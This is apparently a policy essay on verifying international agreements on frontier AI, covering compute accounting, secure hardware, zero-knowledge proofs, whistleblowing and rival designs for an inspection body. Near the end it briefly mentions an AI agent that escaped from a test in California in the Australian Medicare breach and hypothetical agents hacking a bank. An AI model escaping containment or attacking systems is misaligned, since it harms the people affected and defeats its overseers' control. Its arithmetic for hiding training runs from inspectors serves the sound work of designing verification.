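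Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing, need no new technology. A whistleblower's main difficulty is reaching the inspectors without the state noticing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected side regularly send many of its employees to an office secured by the other side, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. The draft treaty on superintelligence would help whistleblowers who have to flee, though asylum law may need an amendment to cover them.

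Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so is about 76 percent. With 20 hand-picked people, it would be under 10 percent. The number of people a secret project needs is probably falling as AI takes over more of the work. The chances also aren't independent, because state intimidation usually affects all employees at once.

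Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a state that relies on a spy's report may be unable to share it with others.

Imperfect detection methods can still deter cheating. In the pause that Gan modelled, a 32 percent chance of detection was enough to make cheating unprofitable. Three independent methods that each had a 15 percent chance of catching a violation would together have a 39 percent chance. Independence is difficult to achieve, however, because a single security service may control the staff, the cameras and the owner of the data centre.

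### How exact the accounting must be

A government could hide forbidden training inside a data centre that it has declared. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, can do up to 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If inspectors can match 90 percent of the chips' time to declared work, the remaining 10 percent is enough for up to 7.8 × 10^25 operations, almost eight times the AI Act's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

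Chips commonly reach about half their peak speed in training, according to Baker and colleagues, which would cut the hidden amount to 3.9 × 10^25 operations, still nearly four times the threshold. To rule out a secret run of 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to account for about 97.4 percent of the chips' time at half speed, or 98.7 percent at peak speed. If the country had ten such clusters and used some time on each for the secret run, the half-speed figure would rise to 99.7 percent.

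Inspectors can't directly measure undeclared chip time. They have to estimate how long the declared work should have taken, and chips can run at anything from below 1 percent to about 90 percent of their peak speed, depending on the task. Suppose an owner declares 3.5 × 10^26 operations over 90 days. That work would fill all 90 days if the chips ran at 45 percent of peak speed, nine-tenths of them at 50 percent, and three-quarters at 60 percent. If inspectors assume 50 percent, the 10 percent gap could be a secret training run or the result of mediocre engineering. Inspectors who assume high efficiency to be safe will accuse honest but inefficient states. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such states reach the assumed efficiency.

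It isn't yet clear whether inspectors can rely on a cluster's power use and network traffic to detect AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that programs can recognise training from these signals with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the programs on operators who disguise their work, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

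Inspectors also need to check that the declared work took place, which they can do by rerunning randomly chosen segments of the declared training. If a tenth of the segments are fake and a rerun always exposes a fake, rerunning 30 segments will catch the owner about 96 percent of the time. But at half speed, the owner needs to fake only 2.6 percent of the segments to free enough time for 10^25 operations, and 30 reruns would miss the fakes almost half the time. Catching at least one with 95 percent confidence would take about 115 reruns.

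The required precision depends on the size of the limit relative to a country's computing power. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, the 10 percent gap would be tolerable because it is too small to hide a run of that size. This supports limits aimed at the largest training runs, where rough accounting is enough, and counts against using the AI Act's lower threshold in a treaty. A company can ask its regulator to accept an honest estimate, but a rival state would see the margin of error as a chance to hide training runs.

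Verification also needs to cover undeclared sites. About 2,600 chips running at half speed could do 10^25 operations in 90 days. At 700 watts each, they would use less than two megawatts, too little to make a building stand out. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take ten times as many chips, which would be much harder to buy, house and power in secret.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

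In the 1980s, arms inspectors found a physical way to verify compliance without full disclosure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the similar SS-25, which carried one. American inspectors could tell which missile was in a canister without opening it, because neutron detectors held nearby picked up a different radiation pattern for one warhead than for three.

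The equivalent for AI would let a developer prove something about a model without handing the model over. Suppose a foreign institute wants to know how often an unreleased American model gives useful answers to dangerous virology questions. The developer won't release the weights, and the institute won't release the questions.

Secure hardware lets two sides test a model without showing each other the model's weights or the test questions. The chip first checks that it is running only approved system software. Both sides then read and approve a short program that will run the test. Each side encrypts its own material, and the chip decrypts the weights and questions only for that program. The program marks the answers and releases only the agreed result, such as a percentage. The chip signs the result with a secret key so that both sides know which program produced it.

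By early 2025, chip designers including NVIDIA, Google and Huawei had built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. UK AISI used it to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced a system that extends it across a rack of 72 chips, so it can handle large models.

Confidential Computing's protection is much less certain to hold against a government. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification, and that in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can sign any result. The chip's designer and the model's developer may also come from the same country, so a foreign tester would have to trust both. Confidential Computing is probably good enough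 for use between allies, or between a regulator and a company, but not yet between rivals.

**Structured transparency** means designing the whole exchange of information so that it serves one agreed purpose and can't serve any other. *Beyond Privacy Tradeoffs with Structured Transparency* (Trask et al., 2020) divides this aim into five requirements. In the virology test, neither side may see the other's input, and the result must not let anyone reconstruct the weights or the questions. The institute needs proof that the weights belong to the real model, and both sides need proof that the agreed program produced the result. The fifth requirement is that neither side can change the rules alone.

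The framework is mainly useful for showing what a technology leaves out. Secure hardware meets the requirement to hide each side's input, but it can't show the institute that the tested model is the one the developer will release, or that the developer has no other model. The framework also works with older technology. In the "trusted cluster" that several researchers propose, the testing side owns and guards the computers, while the developer controls every cable and person leaving the room. No such cluster yet exists for rival states, and structured transparency with frontier developers has reached about the scale of the UK AISI pilot.

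**Zero-knowledge proofs** rely on mathematics instead of trusted machines. For example, a woman can convince a colour-blind inspector that two balls have different colours without revealing which is which. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

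The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would change if any weight changed but that nobody can use to work out the weights. The developer then makes a claim, for example that the model with this fingerprint gave certain answers to certain questions. Specialised software turns every step of the calculation into equations and produces a proof that the developer knows weights that satisfy all of them and match the fingerprint. The institute checks the proof quickly on an ordinary computer and learns nothing else about the weights.

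The difficulty is that producing a proof takes far more computation than the calculation it verifies. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights, though the run itself takes well under a second. Another team proved the training of an image model with 10 million weights, taking about 15 minutes for each small step. Even if proving a calculation took only a thousand times as much computation as doing it, proving a 10^25-operation training run would occupy all 100,000 chips in the example above for more than three years. In April 2026 Ansari still placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature methods. Proofs about a random sample of steps would take much less computation and seem the more likely route to practical use.

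### Does counting computing power miss the point?

Critics object that a limit on computing power restricts only one of the ways to make a model more capable. Developers keep finding methods that need fewer operations for the same result. If the number of operations needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^25 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years, which fewer than a hundred chips could perform in 90 days. A developer can also use little computing power to train a model on the answers of one that took far more, or improve a finished model with a little extra training.

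This objection is right about any fixed limit, and Baker and colleagues largely accept it. They think preventing a particular capability indefinitely is probably not viable. Verification would instead help governments learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before others catch up. This would achieve less than preventing a technology altogether, but it may be quite valuable if the defences get built.

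Governments could also limit the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they might check compliance. Researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas, and the small number of people who can advance the frontier, would make this easier. But checking what people think about is far more intrusive than counting chips, and an agreement that tried it would bring back the secrecy problems of the biological protocol. As AI systems do more research on their own, inspectors would also have fewer people to interview.

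A state needs a certain quantity of uranium for each bomb, and the metal is heavy, radioactive and slow to enrich. Model weights have none of these properties, and a thousand copies cost hardly more than one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance.

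Training uses chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure, so sceptics of verification overstate their case there. They are right about everything after training. No inspector could establish that a government had deleted its last copy of a forbidden model. An agreement could therefore stop states from making new models much more reliably than it could make them give up old ones, which is a good reason to conclude it early.

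### Can people stand in for the missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart concede that the vast majority of their methods need years of research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own work, and another four years to install enough of them. Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful because greater access, such as visits to data centres, can often substitute for technology.

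Inspectors can check where chips are without learning how a model works. They can count chips, seal racks, check serial numbers and return without warning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes going no further than this at first. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters, and would check only whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

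Inspection works much less well for finding out what the chips are doing. A rack that trains a forbidden model looks the same as one that answers customers' questions, so inspectors would have to read code, logs and data. A clever training method may fit in a sentence, which an inspector could remember even if guards searched her bag. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR, and would be unlikely to show a Chinese inspector more. Using inspectors in place of verification technology would therefore require the access that the technology is meant to make unnecessary.

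Inspectors can partly avoid the need for full disclosure by looking at cables to check that the bandwidth between groups of chips is slow, and by asking employees only agreed questions, such as whether they worked on a training run that isn't on the declared list. These methods could support an agreement on the location of chips and the size of training runs long before secure hardware is ready, but someone would still have to test a particular model to find out whether it is dangerous.

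Some of this is easy to try. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, several governments held practice inspections at their own sites to find out what an inspector would learn. A data-centre owner could do the same by asking a team of outsiders to learn as much as possible about its models through managed access. If they learned too much, the owner would know what to cover next time. If they learned almost nothing, the American and Chinese governments would have one less reason to refuse inspections. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, similarly draws on the two countries' past cooperation.

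## Who would carry out international inspection

Inspectors need someone with the authority to send them and a right of entry that the inspected side will respect. An international body could certify whole countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. A central agency could examine models itself. National testing institutes could work as a network, or the United States and China could inspect only each other. The table compares these four designs, assuming the central agency would resemble the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA, as some supporters of such an agency suggest.

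| | State certification | Central agency | Network of institutes | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | National regulators inspect companies, and an international body checks the regulators | The agency's staff, or testers it approves | Each country's own institute | Each side, or a team both accept |
| Whom may they inspect? | Developers in any country that wants a certificate | Developers in member states | Developers that agree, or that national law compels | Developers and data centres in the two countries |
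| Who sees the results? | The national regulator | The agency, and member states as far as they agree | The institute that ran the test, and those it chooses to tell | The two governments |
| What follows a refusal? | The country loses its certificate, and trade with it | The agency reports the refusal to its members | Bad publicity | The other side stops complying |

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and have no authority over companies. To get a certificate, Brazil, for example, would pass a law that met agreed minimum standards and have a Brazilian regulator apply it to developers. The organisation would check the law and the regulator without needing to see any company's model weights, which should reassure governments that worry about leaks. A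 country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies as a service.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. The organisation could require a country to write these bans into its own law before certifying it. Governments usually hesitate to punish each other because each hopes that another will bear the cost. If the bans were already law, they would apply without a new government decision.

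The proposal borrows from the bodies that set rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in 2023. The FAA did not have to accuse any particular airline, and the restriction gave Mexico a strong reason to fix its regulator.

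This worked because Mexican airlines needed the American market. In AI, the American certificate matters most, and the countries enforcing the rules would depend on the United States. If Congress never passed a qualifying law, Kenya and Norway would have to ban goods made with American AI, which probably include much of the software they buy. Few governments would do that, and a government that foresaw the problem might never join.

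Checking regulators is also a poor way to catch a cheating government. The organisation would probably notice a regulator with too few staff or no testing procedure, but it would be much less likely to notice one that was helping a national champion hide a model, because the regulator would supply the records. Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, which is what a rival would most want to check. Certification would therefore suit countries that intend to comply but might do it badly.

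### A central agency

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and within weeks more than 30 countries had backed it. The appeal calls for mandatory testing before release, evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

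An institution that "enables" verification might send its own inspectors or only approve other people's. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but left the form open because some governments have reservations about the UN. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text does not set up an agency or specify thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

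Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. In his closing appeal, he asked states only to begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres wants independent evaluation of advanced models, and comparable national assessments rather than one approach for everybody (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). That sounds more like a network with shared rules than a body like the IAEA. He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

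A central agency has a clear advantage over the alternatives because a small country could have a right to its findings as a member. Its staff could also come from many countries, so rivals might believe its results when they would not believe each other's.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison. He is right about the timing, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took four years to enter into force even after governments had signed it. But Australia would not learn from a prosecution in California what another developer's agents were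 doing, and no American or European prosecutor can enter a laboratory in Hangzhou. Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate an agreement.

A more serious problem with the IAEA comparison is that the United States can exclude from nuclear inspections whatever it considers important to its national security. An AI agency on the same terms would have full inspection rights in countries with no frontier developer, but in the United States and China, where most frontier development happens, it could inspect only what each government allowed.

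### A network of institutes

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the Finnish and Norwegian demand for testing but has doubts about a new institution. He points out that no single organisation runs the internet. One organisation develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names, and regional registries hand out numerical addresses. After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, universities, companies and governments set up their own emergency response teams. A forum called FIRST has connected these teams since 1990.

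Komaitis wants AI testing to grow in the same way. Countries would build up and accredit their own institutes, and agree on standards that make a test in London comparable with one in Nairobi. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with a local language or public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. This approach needs no treaty, and the ten-member network that published joint testing guidance in July is a start.

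The internet precedent is weakest on access. An emergency team in 1990 could examine the infected computers because they belonged to its own university or company. Kenya's institute belongs to the AI network, but it can examine a model on a server in California only if the developer lets it in and the US government doesn't object. Membership did not protect the British institute's access in September, when the White House asked developers to hold back their new models. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and includes controlled access to models among the things a network needs. Without that access, most members could test only the models that anyone can download or buy.

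A treaty could give the network that access. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes one that would require any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to undergo audits of its models, security and management. A network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. But a government willing to let foreign institutes halt its leading company's work would presumably accept a central agency too, so a network with such power would be no easier to agree on than an agency.

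### The United States and China alone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes putting a coalition led by the United States and China in charge of limits on training. More recently, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in November, argues that governments can constrain how frontier models are developed and deployed in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

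Rules about process are easier to inspect than rules about results. If two governments banned any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, an inspector would have to prove that a model lacked that ability, which testing cannot do. If they instead agreed that anyone starting a training run above a certain size must declare it first and stop halfway for tests, the inspector could compare the declarations with the chips and check that the tests took place. This rule might not make the models safe, but the inspector could usually tell whether a declared run had followed it.

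Independent auditing is harder to arrange between two rivals. China would be unlikely to regard METR as independent, and the United States would be unlikely to accept an institute in Shanghai as independent. Applying the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on inspectors' nationality would exclude American and Chinese experts, and so most of the people who have trained a frontier model. Auditors from Singapore or Switzerland could count chips and compare records well enough, but they would find it harder to judge the quality of a safety test.

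If only two countries made an agreement, other countries, such as Japan, would have no right to the inspection results, and the agreement would not limit their developers.

Robert Trager, who led the work on state certification, sees little hope for now of a binding US–China treaty on the pace of AI. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December 2026, Trager recommends a new international body for AI standards, modeled on the boards that govern global finance.

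### Would Washington and Beijing accept any of this?

Researchers at Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, consider enforceable agreements politically untenable at present. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through an international agreement because it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that requires giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

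The American premise is true but incomplete. A treaty would give Congress no new power over OpenAI, but it would bring restraint from Chinese developers, whom Congress can't regulate, in return for American restraint. If Martin and Kelly are right that mutual restraint serves both countries, the United States has an incentive to agree to a treaty, but the present administration either doesn't see it or doesn't believe China would comply.

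Events since September have changed the outlook for American law more than for treaties. No federal agency supervises the White House accord, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, and the planned US–China channel for incident warnings doesn't bind any company. The November elections matter more. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, an AI bill would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and Wiblin names three who have already led on the issue. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder, since it would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, but Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract that much support.

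Such a law would give the US government something to report to other governments. It would not lead to a treaty, because only the president can conclude one and Trump opposes worldwide regulation. The premise has therefore weakened for domestic rules but still holds for binding international ones, probably until at least January 2029.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a form of inspection that Washington might like, a standards body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. The body would test frontier models from any country, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of release in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded warmly. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. Those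 developers often publish their weights, which Americans can download whether or not the models have passed. Other governments would also have little reason to treat a body backed by Washington as international.

The Chinese premise applies only to verification that requires access to weights and training. Counting chips and checking the cables between them requires neither. Where a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, a foreign institute can already test them as deeply as it likes, though the training process stays secret, as it does in America.

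The premise would be stronger if Beijing restricted the release of the most advanced models, as its officials have been discussing with laboratories. The strongest Chinese weights would then be secret, like the American ones, and foreign testers would lose the free access they now have. No public event since September suggests that Beijing would let foreigners into a laboratory. The two governments' plan to exchange testing practices involves no access. Washington would probably be no more welcoming to Chinese inspectors, so Chatham House could have made the same point about both countries.

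A network of institutes is compatible with both premises, because it binds nobody and has access only where companies or laws allow it. A central body that sets standards and collects incident reports is also compatible with both, but an agency with its own inspectors inside laboratories is compatible with neither. State certification avoids the Chinese objection, since Chinese officials would inspect Chinese companies, but the United States would need a new federal law. An agreement between the two countries on chips and the size of training runs also avoids the Chinese objection. It is the only design that would give the United States Chinese restraint in exchange for its own, but it needs an American president who wants that exchange.

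Other countries need not wait for the United States and China to join an inspection body. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends the UN's civil aviation body as a better precedent than nuclear control. The Soviet Union stayed away from the wartime Chicago conference that led to that body and did not join until 1970, by which time its standards were well established. The Soviet absence did limited harm because few Soviet airliners flew to the West. American and Chinese AI models, however, would be in daily use in every member state. An inspection body without one of these countries could agree on how to test models, but would depend on that country's developers for access to them before release.

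### Countries without developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and they object that others write the standards and hold the results. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that small states often get no say in rules that affect them, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July had never taken part in a discussion of AI.

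A country that accepted another's test results under mutual recognition would still need to run some tests of its own, because a test in English may reveal little about how a model behaves in Barbados. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Many countries also could not act on a warning. High-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

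Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a switch to cut off a model in an emergency. She wants the switch to be a condition of purchase, which would need no treaty. But a developer could decline to sell to a country of fewer than 300,000 people, so Caribbean governments would do better to buy together. The switch would work only on models that Barbados had bought, so it would not stop an agent that escaped from a test in California, as in the Australian Medicare breach. Liability would cover that case if a California court enforced the Barbadian judgment.

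Guterres has proposed a fund to help countries build up their expertise, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the summit's closing declaration names no donors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest kind of audit costs $300,000, so $3 billion would pay for 10,000 of them, far more than the world's developers would need. Inspection would be limited by access and a shortage of skilled people rather than by money.

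A memo described by Uppsala University (2026) suggests that mid-sized economies instead pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own frontier models, so that they neither depend on foreign systems nor fall behind by avoiding them. Chatham House cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a future training run could require $100 billion, or $5 billion each for a partnership of 20 countries. A successful partnership would have a model that the US and China wanted to inspect, and could ask for access to theirs in return. Barbados would then have a third supplier to choose from, but others would still hold the test results.

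Chatham House says that many developing countries care more about getting AI infrastructure and computing power than about strict governance. A country in that position may sign whatever its supplier prefers. Proposals that offer something besides rules are most likely to appeal to it, such as the monitoring service in Trager and colleagues' scheme, which would give a small regulator experts it could not afford to hire. Trager and colleagues also want countries without frontier developers to have seats on the organisation's board, where they would vote on the standards before anyone applied them.
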